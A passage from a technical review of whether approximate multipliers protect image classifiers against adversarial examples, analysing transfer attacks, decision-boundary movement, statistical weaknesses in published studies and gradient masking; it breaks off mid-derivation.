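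*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) bases a defence on a version of this argument. A minimum-size adversarial example lies on the boundary of the network it came from, so it is less likely to affect a second network whose boundary is deliberately different. *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of quantised networks for small devices, found that on two image tasks the gradients of the 32-bit networks were at right angles to those of the 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions. This would help to explain why adversarial examples transferred poorly between them. However, a gradient describes the network at only one point, and rounding can distort it, so the boundaries themselves were probably not at right angles.

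Undefended networks show the same effect. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer between separately trained, undefended MNIST networks. With a single gradient step of L2 length up to 5, 95% of the adversarial examples transferred between two fully connected networks and 68% between two convolutional ones. They also tried an optimisation method that can find smaller changes on the fully connected pair, and only 17% of those examples transferred. Carlini–Wagner examples had the same 17% success rate against the approximate AlexNet. The match is a coincidence, but the MNIST result shows that finely tuned attacks can transfer poorly even when both networks are vulnerable.

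Quantised networks are a closer comparison because their arithmetic is also inexact. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial examples transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks quantised to different numbers of bits. Yet quantisation by itself gave poor protection against several well-known attacks. Quantisation would produce both results if it moved the decision boundary without moving it farther from the inputs.

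The direction explanation only partly fits the results for the eight attacks. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, both good at finding small changes, transferred worst, as expected. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack also look for small changes, but on MNIST they transferred better than FGSM, which should normally push most images well past the boundary. This may be because some attack software searches for the smallest budget that works on each image, which would leave FGSM's images close to the boundary too. Guesmi and colleagues don't give the budgets for these tests, so it is hard to tell whether that happened here.

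Every attack built on a substitute fooled the exact LeNet-5 every time, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which normally stop just past the boundary of the network they run on. Given what Tramèr and colleagues found, 100% is surprisingly high for a separately trained network. The substitute may have been a near-perfect copy, or the attacks may have gone well past its boundary. If they did, the approximate boundary must have moved a long way in those directions, farther from the exact one than the substitute's boundary was. Alternatively, the percentages may cover only images that had already fooled the exact network.

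### Labels that change without an attack

Ordinary images can be used to estimate the boundary's movement without any attack. If a correctly classified image gets a wrong label when the multiplier changes, the boundary has moved past it. With Ax-FPM in every layer, this happened to about one in seven of AlexNet's correctly classified images and more than a quarter of VGG-11's. The approximate networks misclassify these images without any perturbation, so any claim that the boundary is farther away on average has to count their distances as zero. A test that starts from images the approximate network gets right leaves them out.

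The transfer tests approximated only the convolution layers. *Defending with Errors* reports that with this setup AlexNet kept 95% of its correct labels and VGG-11 kept 78.87%. The approximate AlexNet would therefore have misclassified about 5% of the images without any attack, so a good part of HopSkipJump's 12% transfer rate could be ordinary mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding images that the target network already misclassified.

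Most of this movement doesn't show up in overall accuracy because gains and losses cancel. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81% to 79.34% with Ax-FPM, whereas losing 5% of the correct labels would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. If the 5% figure and the accuracy figures describe the same set-up, the approximate network must have gained about 2.4 points by correcting some of the exact network's mistakes. At least 6% of all images would then have changed label. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026), 8-bit and 6-bit copies of a small language model scored 49.5% and 49.8% on multiple-choice questions but gave different answers to 15.8% of them.

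The labels that change are mostly ones the network assigned with low confidence. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most inputs on which a network and its quantised copy disagree have small margins. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compared the outputs of four image classifiers with those of their quantised versions. On the inputs where the outputs of ResNet-50's two versions differed most, accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 70.8% on the rest. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern.

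A minimal adversarial example has a margin close to zero because the attacker stops changing the image as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so it is among the inputs most likely to change label under any disturbance. Since that boundary separates the true class from a wrong one, the new label will often be correct. An approximate multiplier can therefore restore the correct label to many such images without making the original images any harder to attack.

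The boundary also moves farther in some places than in others. In the 2022 study, one form of 8-bit quantisation changed the labels of some inputs that the original network had classified with high confidence. The researchers took this as evidence that quantisation had moved the boundary a lot in some areas.

Two versions of a classifier can agree on clean images even if the decision boundary has moved elsewhere. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a 32-bit digit classifier with its 16-bit version and found no disagreements on the MNIST test set. A search that altered the test images by up to 0.4 per pixel then quickly found many inputs on which the two versions disagreed.

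Even rounding differences leave gaps between decision boundaries that an attacker can find. When Möller and colleagues searched for CIFAR-10 images that two libraries would label differently, they succeeded for 9% to 18% of starting images on ordinary processors, and for 95% or 96% when one library ran on a graphics processor. The gaps are tiny, and the largest spanned about 100,000 neighbouring floating-point values. For a fairly bright pixel, that is a change of about 0.006, or one and a half brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

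Such differences rarely change labels by accident. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters the network so that its boundary runs very close to a chosen image. Rounding alone can then make two graphics processors return different labels for that image, and the attack worked more than 90% of the time for nearly every pair of processors. Ax-FPM's errors are much larger than rounding errors, so they can change the labels of images much farther from the boundary.

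### Measuring the distance between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between two networks' decision boundaries. They moved from an image in a chosen direction, in steps of 0.05, until the first network's label changed, and then did the same with the second network. The gap in that direction is the absolute difference between the two distances moved. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input.

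In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two undefended MNIST networks were 0.32 apart on average in L2, while the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image. A change of about 2 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attack used changes of length 5. When the second network was adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples), the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) likewise found that the boundaries of different image classifiers align very well, and gave this as part of the reason attacks transfer.

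The method suits Ax-FPM because it uses only labels, so a damaged gradient doesn't affect it. At 9 seconds per image for the approximate bfloat16 LeNet-5, covering a distance of 1.64 would take about five minutes for each image and direction. The method would have to drop the absolute difference, though, which shows how far the boundary moved but not whether it moved outwards or inwards.

The result also depends on the directions in which the researchers measure distance. If they used only directions that an attack had found on the exact network, the approximate network's boundary would tend to look farther away even if both networks had the same robust radius, because those directions were selected for reaching the exact network's boundary in an unusually short distance. They would also need directions found on the approximate network, which would tend to favour the opposite conclusion.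 A fair comparison would measure each network in the direction where its own boundary is closest, which requires attacking the approximate network well.

A reverse transfer test would be easier. If the approximate boundary is farther away in every direction, it encloses the exact one. Any image that crosses the approximate boundary must then have crossed the exact boundary too, so every adversarial example built on the approximate network should also fool the exact one. If the boundary has only moved, transfer from the approximate network to the exact one should be poor as well.

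If attacks transferred well from the approximate network to the exact one but poorly the other way, that would be good evidence for a boundary that is farther away. Guesmi and colleagues say they will consider both directions, but their tables only cover transfer from exact to approximate. They could have tested the other direction by running the exact network once on each image they already had from their white-box attacks. *TREND* (2020) found highly asymmetric transfer between full-precision networks and networks with coarsely quantised inputs.

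### An overshoot that guarantees transfer

In the one-dimensional example, an attack always transferred once it overshot by more than the boundary had moved. The same reasoning works for real networks if the overshoot is measured by the margin. Write m_E(x) for the exact network's margin at an input x and m_A(x) for the approximate network's, both for the true class. Suppose the two never differ by more than some number κ:

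|m_A(x) − m_E(x)| ≤ κ for every x.

Now take an adversarial example x′ whose margin on the exact network is below −κ. Then

m_A(x′) ≤ m_E(x′) + κ < 0,

so the approximate network misclassifies x′ too. The attacker needs to know nothing about the multiplier beyond a rough idea of κ.

A failed transfer also gives a lower bound on how much the margin changed. If the exact network gives an image a margin of −5 and the approximate network classifies it correctly, the two margins differ by more than 5 at that image. That is much better evidence of a large change in the network than a failed transfer of an image that had barely crossed the exact network's boundary.

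Ax-FPM makes scores larger, so the two margins can differ a lot even where the boundary hasn't moved. Dividing m_A by the positive constant that makes κ smallest, before comparing the margins, corrects for this. The division doesn't change the sign of m_A, so the argument still holds.

This suggests an experiment with high-confidence adversarial examples. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, also called κ, which makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads every other class by at least κ. One would build examples on the exact network with κ at 0 and then at steadily higher values, and record the transfer rate and the size of the changes. The attack, which is the slow part, would run at full speed on ordinary hardware.

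The overshoot values should suit the network. The exact LeNet-5 had a softmax confidence of 0.8 or less on most digits. If only two classes matter, a confidence of 0.8 means outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, which is a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. An overshoot of 2 would already make the exact network about as confident in the wrong answer as it usually was in the right one.

Guesmi and colleagues mention that κ can improve transfer, but they give no value for it and count an attack as successful once the margin reaches zero. *Defending with Errors* uses a version of PGD that aims for maximum confidence and completes all its steps even after the label has changed, but it describes this only for the tests of the approximate bfloat16 multiplier, which were white-box. Neither paper reports a transfer test with high-confidence examples against Ax-FPM.

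*TREND* ran such tests on quantised networks, with κ set to 30 for quantised weights and 15 for quantised activations. It also found that very few attacks transferred to networks whose inputs had only one or two bits per value. Quantisation that coarse discards most of the detail in an image, so it can change the margin a lot.

If transfer to the Ax-FPM network rose towards 100% with only slightly larger changes, the low published figures would mostly reflect how little the attacks overshot the decision boundary. If transfer stayed low even at high confidence, the two networks must be very different functions, but the approximate one could still be easy to fool with attacks designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues built a case like this by adding a pattern to two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, which a quadratic classifier relied on but a linear one couldn't use. An ordinary FGSM attack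 fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither change worked on the other classifier.

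## Whether other approximate multipliers give the same protection

Ax-FPM and HEAP both stopped most transferred attacks, but both are floating-point designs from much the same group of researchers. If inexact multiplication in general made networks harder to fool, other approximate multipliers should do the same. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tried eight others on a digit classifier and found that some made it easier to fool.

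### Eight circuits from a public library

Siddique and Hoque trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and built adversarial examples on it with ten attacks. Six use gradients: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM, roughly PGD without the random start), each in an L2 and an L∞ version. The other four add random noise or reduce the contrast. Siddique and Hoque then converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers and ran the images through nine versions of it, one with an exact multiplier and eight with approximate multipliers in the convolution layers. The approximate multipliers came from EvoApprox8b, a library of approximate circuits. The exact 8-bit version is a good control because it differs from the others only in the multiplier.

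The table gives the accuracy of these networks in per cent. L40 and JV3 are the two circuits that did worst.

| Attack and budget | Exact | L40 | JV3 | Other six circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 90 | 93 | 91–98 |
| Contrast reduction, L2, 1.5 | 98 | 87 | 45 | 90–98 |
| PGD, L∞, 0.05 | 97 | 85 | 70 | 87–96 |
| BIM, L∞, 0.2 | 54 | 23 | 25 | 40–56 |
| BIM, L∞, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-known figure from the paper is that contrast reduction lowered an approximate network's accuracy by 53% and the exact network's by only 0.06%. A loss of 0.06% would be 6 images out of 10,000, which suggests that the researchers used the whole MNIST test set, so sampling error is negligible. But the text attributes the 53% loss to L40, while the detailed results show that it belongs to JV3. The 53% is also measured from the exact network's accuracy of 98%. Measured from JV3's own starting accuracy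 of 93%, the loss is 48 points. The other seven approximate networks lost between 0 and 3 points, so the large loss is limited to one circuit.

The same is true of PGD at a budget of 0.05. JV3 lost 23 points and the exact network 1, but the other seven lost between 2 and 5. Large losses were more widespread under BIM at 0.2. L40 lost 67 points, JV3 68 and the exact network 44, while three of the approximate networks lost slightly less than the exact one.

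JV3 probably collapses under contrast reduction because its multiplier receives the same small number almost everywhere. Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards mid-grey, and an L2 change of 1.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is only about 0.05 per pixel, so the black background of a digit becomes a very dark grey. If the multiplier's products of that number are wrong in one direction, the errors add up. Random noise would give it many different numbers, whose errors could partly cancel, and JV3 did keep its full 93% under uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. Making only the first layer exact and reducing the contrast again would test this explanation.

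The FGSM results support the same conclusion. As the L∞ budget rose from 0.05 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05, JV3's accuracy was 71%, 77%, 83%, 41% and 53%. Siddique and Hoque attribute such reversals to errors that change abruptly with the data. But true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.15 may also change it by 0.05. PGD had already reduced JV3's accuracy to 70% at 0.05, so its robust accuracy at 0.15 is at most 70%, and the FGSM figure of 83% is at least 13 points too high.

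The gradient attacks in this study are transfer tests, like most of those on Ax-FPM. An image that fools an approximate network is a real adversarial example for it, even if the attacker made it on another network, so JV3's losses prove that the network is vulnerable at those budgets. When an approximate network classifies an attacked image correctly, it may not be robust, because the image may have transferred badly. Contrast reduction doesn't involve transfer, because the distortion depends only on the image and the budget. But it is a weak attack, so the exact network's 98% doesn't mean that its robust radius is usually above 1.5.

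Approximation also helped in some cases. Siddique and Hoque tested AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with seven other circuits and found little difference from the exact network under gradient attacks. Under uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, the exact network scored 47% and the approximate ones scored between 47% and 58%. Another circuit, L1G, raised LeNet-5's accuracy under PGD but lowered it under contrast reduction, so whether it counts as a defence depends on the attack.

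### Attacks that go well past the boundary

At an L∞ budget of 0.25 or more, BIM and PGD examples built on the original network reduced its accuracy and that of all eight approximate networks to 0%, even though Siddique and Hoque assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the multipliers. The attacks probably pushed the images further past the decision boundary than the multipliers had moved it.

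*DNNShield* (2022) reports a similar pattern in larger networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. It used the confidence settings of the Carlini–Wagner attack and the related EAD attack to produce adversarial examples that the original network misclassified with increasing confidence. Most approximation methods worked fairly well against examples of low and medium confidence, but methods with a fixed error rate, the kind used in earlier work, were not enough against high-confidence examples. This conclusion favours the paper's own proposal, random errors that vary with the input, but it is consistent with the MNIST results.

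Another result from Siddique and Hoque is hard to believe. BIM examples built on the exact LeNet-5 with a budget of 0.05 lowered an approximate LeNet-5's accuracy from 98% to 97%. Examples built on AlexNet with the same budget lowered it to 9%, even though the approximate AlexNet scored only 67% on clean digits. Attacks transfer between different network designs, but they rarely work so much better than attacks built on nearly the same network. I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on it.

 

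### One image in 64

*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* is more favourable to approximation. Askarizadeh and colleagues tested six multipliers of two types, DRUM and ScaleTRIM. DRUM uses only the leading 3 or 4 bits of each number, and its errors average out to about zero. ScaleTRIM also shortens the numbers, then adds a correction. They tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, and ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, against the FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks.

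On LeNet-5, the best approximate networks gained 1.5625 points of robust accuracy over the exact one, and the worst lost 10.9375. On ResNet-50, the largest gain was 10 points and the largest loss was 30. On VGG-19, the largest gain was 12 points and the largest loss was 10.

The researchers say only that they used a subset of the test images, but its size can be estimated from the percentages. For LeNet-5, 1.5625% is exactly 1/64 and 10.9375% is 7/64, so the number of images must be a multiple of 64 and is most likely 64. In that case, the gain would be a single image. The figures for the larger networks are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 images.

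If a network's true accuracy under an attack is p, the standard error of an estimate from n images is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points for 64 images and 7.1 for 50. With the full test set of 10,000 images, it would be 0.5 points.

Both networks saw the same images, so a fairer test uses only the images on which they disagree. A gain of 10 points on 50 images is a net 5 images. In the most favourable case, the approximate network got 5 images right that the exact one got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the multiplier made no real difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all 5 would fall on the same side 6% of the time. If the split was 8 to 3, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 23% of the time.

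The gains are also the largest from a great many comparisons. Askarizadeh and colleagues report running times that imply about 4,200 evaluations for each network. Results at neighbouring budgets are closely related, so far fewer of these comparisons are independent, but a few gains of 10 or 12 points would be unsurprising even if approximation had no effect.

The 30-point loss with the 3-bit version of DRUM is harder to dismiss, because it is a net loss of 15 images out of 50. That multiplier had already lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 93.54% to 86.16%. On this evidence, a crude multiplier can do real harm, and the benefits of the milder ones are too small to distinguish from noise.

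### The control that matters most

The approximate networks in these last two studies use 8-bit numbers, and the change from floating point to 8 bits can itself stop attacks from transferring. Siddique and Hoque found that, under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.2, quantisation alone raised LeNet-5's accuracy by 58 points, to 59%. Replacing the exact multiplier with an approximate one then left accuracy unchanged or reduced it, and with the L40 multiplier it fell to 24%. They concluded that approximation counteracts quantisation.

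Della Torca's doctoral thesis, *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning*, compared floating-point, quantised and approximate versions of three networks on CIFAR-10: a small network called MinNet and two ResNets with 8 and 24 layers. A search program chose an EvoApprox multiplier for each layer. Della Torca used only images that all three versions classified correctly, so the transfer rates exclude mistakes the networks make without an attack.

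The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples built on the floating-point network that fooled its quantised version, followed by the percentage that fooled its approximate version.

| Attack | MinNet | ResNet8 | ResNet24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 36 / 31 | 16 / 16 | 12 / 13 |
| PGD | 36 / 34 | 16 / 14 | 14 / 12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 72 / 69 | 51 / 43 | 52 / 49 |
| DeepFool | 89 / 87 | 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
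| One-pixel | 62 / 59 | 34 / 30 | 30 / 17 |

In most cases the quantised network, with its exact multiplier, resisted transfer about as well as the approximate one. Anyone who compared only the floating-point and approximate versions would credit the multiplier with protection that was already there. (The DeepFool figures for MinNet and ResNet24 agree to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.)

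The attacks also rank differently than they did for Guesmi and colleagues. With Ax-FPM, Carlini–Wagner examples transferred worst, but here they transferred much better than PGD examples. Della Torca's BIM and PGD increased the perturbation in small steps of 1/255, so their images may have only just crossed the decision boundary. An attack's settings seem to affect transfer more than the choice of attack does.

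The thesis also contains some of the best evidence in favour of approximation. The one-pixel attack changes very few pixels and chooses them using the network's output scores instead of gradients, so Della Torca could run it directly on every version. On ResNet8, the attack succeeded 51% of the time against the quantised network and 27% against the approximate one. On ResNet24 the rates were 44% and 30%, and on MinNet there was almost no difference. Neither poor transfer nor a missing gradient can explain these gaps.

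The earlier results may still reflect a weak search by the attack. In a later experiment, Della Torca allowed the attack to change up to 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and it fooled the approximate networks on 90% to 98% of images. For ResNet8 the rate was above 92%. There are no matching figures for the exact networks, so it is unclear whether the attack could have fooled them by changing fewer pixels.

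Della Torca then tried the images from this experiment on other networks, which amounts to the reverse transfer test that Guesmi and colleagues left out. Depending on the network, only 55% to 79% of the images fooled the quantised version that the approximate one came from, so the approximate boundary must lie inside the exact one in some places. An attacker who has only an approximate chip can still use it to build many working attacks on its exact counterpart. Far fewer of the images, 12% to 43%, fooled networks of a different design.

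Approximation may also weaken other defences. One way to detect an adversarial example is to flip, shift or rescale the image and see how much the network's output changes, since it tends to change more for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. These three transformations separated adversarial from ordinary images well with the floating-point ResNets. With the quantised and approximate versions, nearly all the transformations Della Torca tried did badly, possibly because the arithmetic errors hide the effect of the transformation.

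Della Torca concludes that these approximate networks are not vulnerable to gradient-based attacks because their loss cannot be differentiated. But Della Torca ran those attacks only on the floating-point networks, and an attacker can use a substitute for the missing gradient.

### Weights from a different training run

Elias's master's thesis, *Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense* (2025), separates the effect of the arithmetic from that of the weights. Elias trained one set of ResNets on CIFAR-10 in floating point and another with 8-bit quantisation, then ran each set of weights in both kinds of arithmetic.

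FGSM examples built on the floating-point ResNet-8 reduced its accuracy to 2.5%. The quantisation-trained weights scored 18.5% on the same examples in both floating-point and quantised arithmetic, so the difference did not come from the quantised arithmetic. When Elias built the examples on the quantised network instead, the floating-point weights were more accurate, so each set of weights looked more robust against attacks built on the other.

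Elias then added approximation to an adversarially trained ResNet-32. The multiplier has 256 settings, from exact to very rough, and a search program chose one for nearly every layer. Accuracy on PGD examples built on an ordinary floating-point ResNet-32 rose from 53.7% to 58.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.86 points. The gain is too large to be sampling error with 10,000 test images. It contradicts the claim that approximation always works against quantisation, and Elias suggests that the wider choice of settings and the quantisation-aware training explain the difference.

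The gain is small, however, compared with the effect of changing the network used to build the examples. With BIM, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-32 scored more than 45% on examples built on an ordinary network with different weights. When Elias built the examples on an adversarially trained network, the scores fell to between 13% and 16%. The search also selected settings for their performance on one fixed set of adversarial images, so some of the 4-point gain may not carry over to new attacks.

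### Mixing multipliers

*Robust DCNN* (2026), the follow-up to the study by Askarizadeh and colleagues, also searches for a good multiplier for each layer. For ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.15, it reports simultaneous gains of 31% in accuracy and 30% in robustness over the accurate model.

The 31% can't be a gain in clean accuracy over an exact network like the one in the earlier study. That ResNet-50 already scored 93.54% on clean images, too high for a 31% gain in either percentage points or relative terms. The 31% could be a gain in accuracy under attack, or the baseline could be a network that did badly for some other reason, such as poor quantisation.

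The 30% gain in robustness depends on the source of the gradient. Both studies use AdaPT software, which stores each multiplier as a table of products. The table has no useful derivative, so an attack on the network needs a gradient from exact multiplication or some other substitute. If the adversarial examples came from the exact ResNet-50, the search may have produced a mixture of multipliers that resists those images especially well, and a new attack on the finished mixture could succeed much more often.

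Another approach is to run several multipliers and combine the results. In *Increasing Robustness against Adversarial Attacks through Ensemble of Approximate Multipliers* (2022), Atoofian built a multiplier that can switch between one exact and several approximate versions of an internal part called a compressor. The network classifies each image once with every version, then averages the outputs or takes a vote. According to Elias, this raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 15 to 45 points, depending on the attack, but with 12 approximate versions each image takes 13 times as long. This slowdown cancels much of the benefit of using approximate hardware.

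In Atoofian's own comparison, a network with quantised weights and ordinary activations needed fewer resources than the whole ensemble and, Della Torca reports, was almost as robust. A later design by Sajadimanesh and Atoofian combines an exact model, for accuracy on clean images, with an approximate one, for robustness. Askarizadeh and colleagues object that the design needs both models, which limits the energy savings, and that it was tested only on networks with up to three convolution layers.

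### Why the results disagree

The published error figures use different scales, so comparing them directly can't show whether the size of the errors explains the disagreement. Guesmi and colleagues deliberately chose a very inaccurate design, Ax-FPM, whose 33% error is relative to each correct product. Siddique and Hoque give L40's mean error as 1.54% of the multiplier's whole output range. Two 8-bit numbers can have a product of up to 65,025, so an error of 1.54% is about 1,000, as much as the product of 20 and 50.

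Della Torca lists both measures of error for a set of similar circuits. One with a mean error of 0.52% of the range has a mean relative error of 27%, and one with 3.08% has a mean relative error of 136%. L40's relative error may therefore be larger than Ax-FPM's. Ax-FPM's relative error is also no larger for small numbers than for large ones, whereas an integer circuit like L40 can have a large relative error on small numbers, such as those for dark pixels.

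The multipliers also differ in bias, from strongly upward in Ax-FPM to almost none in DRUM, but HEAP's results suggest that bias matters little for blocking transferred attacks. Siddique and Hoque report no bias for their circuits, which makes JV3's failure harder to explain.

The studies also differ in which layers they approximate and where their adversarial examples come from.

| Study | Approximate layers | Source of the gradient attacks |
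|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues, transfer tests | Convolution | Exact network or a substitute |
| Siddique and Hoque | Convolution | Exact network before quantisation |
| Askarizadeh and colleagues | All in LeNet-5, convolution in the others | Called white-box, gradient not explained |
| Della Torca | Convolution and fully connected | Floating-point network |
| Elias, approximation tests | All but the last | Floating-point network with other weights |

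The choice of layers could matter a great deal, because much of the damage in AlexNet and VGG-11 came from the first layer. But the last column is the bigger obstacle to comparing multipliers. In Elias's experiments, switching the network that supplied the adversarial examples changed accuracy by 30 points or more, while the best choice of multiplier settings changed it by 4 to 7. A fair ranking of multipliers would need attacks built for each approximate network, using a gradient that is accurate enough for that network to be useful.

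## How approximate arithmetic can hide the gradient

Suppose someone changes only the code that computes an image classifier's gradient, so that it always returns zero. The classifier still assigns every image the same label as before, so its decision boundary hasn't moved and every adversarial example still works. But FGSM now returns the original image, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The network would appear almost impossible to fool in an evaluation based on these two attacks.

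This is an extreme case of gradient masking, which is any condition where a network's gradient doesn't help find adversarial examples that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, and criticises defences that rely on it for exploiting weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. An approximate multiplier can mask a gradient even if nobody intended it to.

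### Three ways to lose a gradient

Training can cause gradient masking by leaving a network with gradients that point in unhelpful directions. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by how a defence is built, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong gradients, caused by a step in the defence that has no useful derivative or by numerically unstable calculations. An approximate multiplier can easily cause them because its output jumps as its inputs change.

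Random gradients come from defences that make random choices every time they run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A deterministic approximate multiplier can't cause this, because the same image always produces the same scores and gradient. *Defending with Errors* calls the errors random noise but acknowledges that they don't vary over time for the same input. The paper also argues that 4-bit quantised networks are easier to reverse-engineer because they are deterministic, but a network running on Ax-FPM is deterministic too.

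Gradients can vanish or explode because computing them involves multiplying many factors together. The product shrinks to almost nothing if most of the factors are small and becomes extremely large if most are large. Athalye and colleagues found this mainly in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. An approximate multiplier adds no such loop, but it can enlarge a network's scores, and large scores shrink the gradient of the usual loss.

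### A staircase in place of a slope

A made-up multiplier shows how shattering works. It computes the exact product and rounds it down to a multiple of 4:

M(a, b) = 4 · floor(ab / 4),

where floor drops everything after the decimal point. For a = 13 and b = 7, the exact product is 91 and M gives 88. If a rises to 13.1, the exact product becomes 91.7, but M still gives 88. The slope of M with respect to a is therefore 0 at this point. The slope of the exact product is 7, because raising a by 1 adds 7.

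M does respond to a, but in steps. Its output stays at 88 until a reaches about 13.14 and then jumps to 92. Between 13.14 and 13.15 the output rises by 4, which is a slope of 400. Neither 0 nor 400 would help an attacker, but a comparison over a wider interval does:

(M(17, 7) − M(9, 7)) / 8 = (116 − 60) / 8 = 7.

The perfect match is partly luck, because moving a by 4 happens to change the product by a whole number of steps. But rounding down always lowers a product by less than 4, so an estimate over the interval a ± h is always within 2/h of the true slope. At h = 4 the estimate is off by at most 0.5, but at h = 0.1 it could be off by almost 20.

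Real circuits behave similarly. *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining of Deep Learning* (Meng, Burleson and De Micheli, 2025) describes a 7-bit multiplier that leaves out the six lowest columns of the long multiplication. When one input is 10, this circuit outputs 64 for every value of the other input from 8 to 15, while the exact product rises from 80 to 150. The output then jumps when the other input reaches 16. Meng and colleagues explain that zero slopes stop a network from learning, and that the spikes at the edges of the steps make training unstable.

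Ax-FPM is less regular. Its AMA5 adders only copy their inputs, so in an array made entirely of them, each output digit is a copy of one digit from the 24 rows. The rows contain 576 digits and the product of two mantissas has 48, so at least 528 of them have no effect on the result. A small change to an input may therefore leave the output unchanged or make it jump.

### What the software returns as a gradient

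Software usually computes a gradient by applying a stored derivative rule to each operation and combining the results, rather than by nudging the inputs and measuring the change. For exact multiplication, the rule says that the derivative of ab with respect to a is b. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that every function on a digital computer that isn't constant changes in jumps, because numbers have a limited number of digits. Strictly speaking, then, even an ordinary network's gradient describes an ideal formula and not the function the computer runs. With exact multiplication, the jumps are so small that this seldom matters. With an approximate multiplier they can be large, and somebody has to choose which derivative rule to use for it.

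One option is to differentiate the staircase itself, which gives zero almost everywhere. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that automatic differentiation can't provide a gradient for a network with such a step.

The most common choice is the straight-through estimator, which treats the approximate multiplier as exact when it computes the gradient. *AdaPT* (Danopoulos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the simulator that Askarizadeh and colleagues used relies on it for retraining. According to Meng and colleagues, every earlier framework for retraining networks with approximate multipliers also used it. *FAME* (Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues, 2026) goes further, retraining networks entirely with exact 32-bit multiplication and using the approximate circuit only for testing.

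Meng and colleagues propose a rule that reflects the actual circuit. They average the multiplier's outputs over a window of neighbouring inputs, which smooths out the steps, and take the slope of the averages. *ApproxTrain* (2022) uses the approximate multiplier in both the forward pass and the backward pass, where the software works back from the loss to compute the gradient. It therefore applies the exact rule using inexact multiplications.

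The table shows the gradient each rule would pass back to a in the made-up example if the gradient arriving from later layers is 1.

| Rule | Gradient for a |
|---|---|
| Slope of the staircase itself | 0 |
| Slope of the exact multiplier | 7 |
| Slope of the averages, with a window of ±4 | 6.9 |
| Exact rule, calculated with M | 4 |

If the incoming gradient were 0.5, the last rule would give M(0.5, 7) = 0. A multiplier that rounds down can therefore reduce small gradients to zero, even though the rule is correct.

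The choice of rule can make a large difference. Li, Li and Gupta (2022), in *Training Neural Networks for Execution on Approximate Hardware*, trained a small ResNet for stochastic computing, a kind of hardware that represents numbers as streams of random bits. They simulated the hardware accurately when running the network and changed only how they computed the gradient. The network reached 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, no better than guessing, when they used the gradient of ordinary addition, and 79.76% when they used the gradient of a smooth function that imitated the hardware's addition.

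The effect is usually smaller for multipliers. Meng and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 for one crude 8-bit multiplier and got 73.15% accuracy with the straight-through estimator and 90.60% with their own rule. For one of the more accurate 7-bit multipliers, both rules gave about 93.3%. How well the exact multiplier's slope works as a substitute evidently depends on the circuit.

These experiments concern training, but attacks use the same backward pass, extended one step further to the pixels. The choice of rule for that pass could determine whether the same chip looks invulnerable or easy to fool. A bad choice weakens the evaluation without making the chip any safer, because a real attacker can choose a better rule.

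*Defending with Errors* simulates both the forward and backward passes and gives its white-box attacker "full access to approximate gradients", but it doesn't define those gradients. It calls the approximate multiplication "locally non differentiable" and suggests that an attacker could replace its gradient with a surrogate function's, which is the idea behind BPDA.

### How large scores shrink the gradient

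Even a perfect rule for the multiplier leaves another possible problem at the network's last step. FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class y is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to a score zᵢ is e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is simply the softmax output pᵢ. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. Together they give

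∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ,

where tᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient with respect to the image adds up the gradients of the scores, each weighted by this difference:

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ.

With only two classes, this simplifies to
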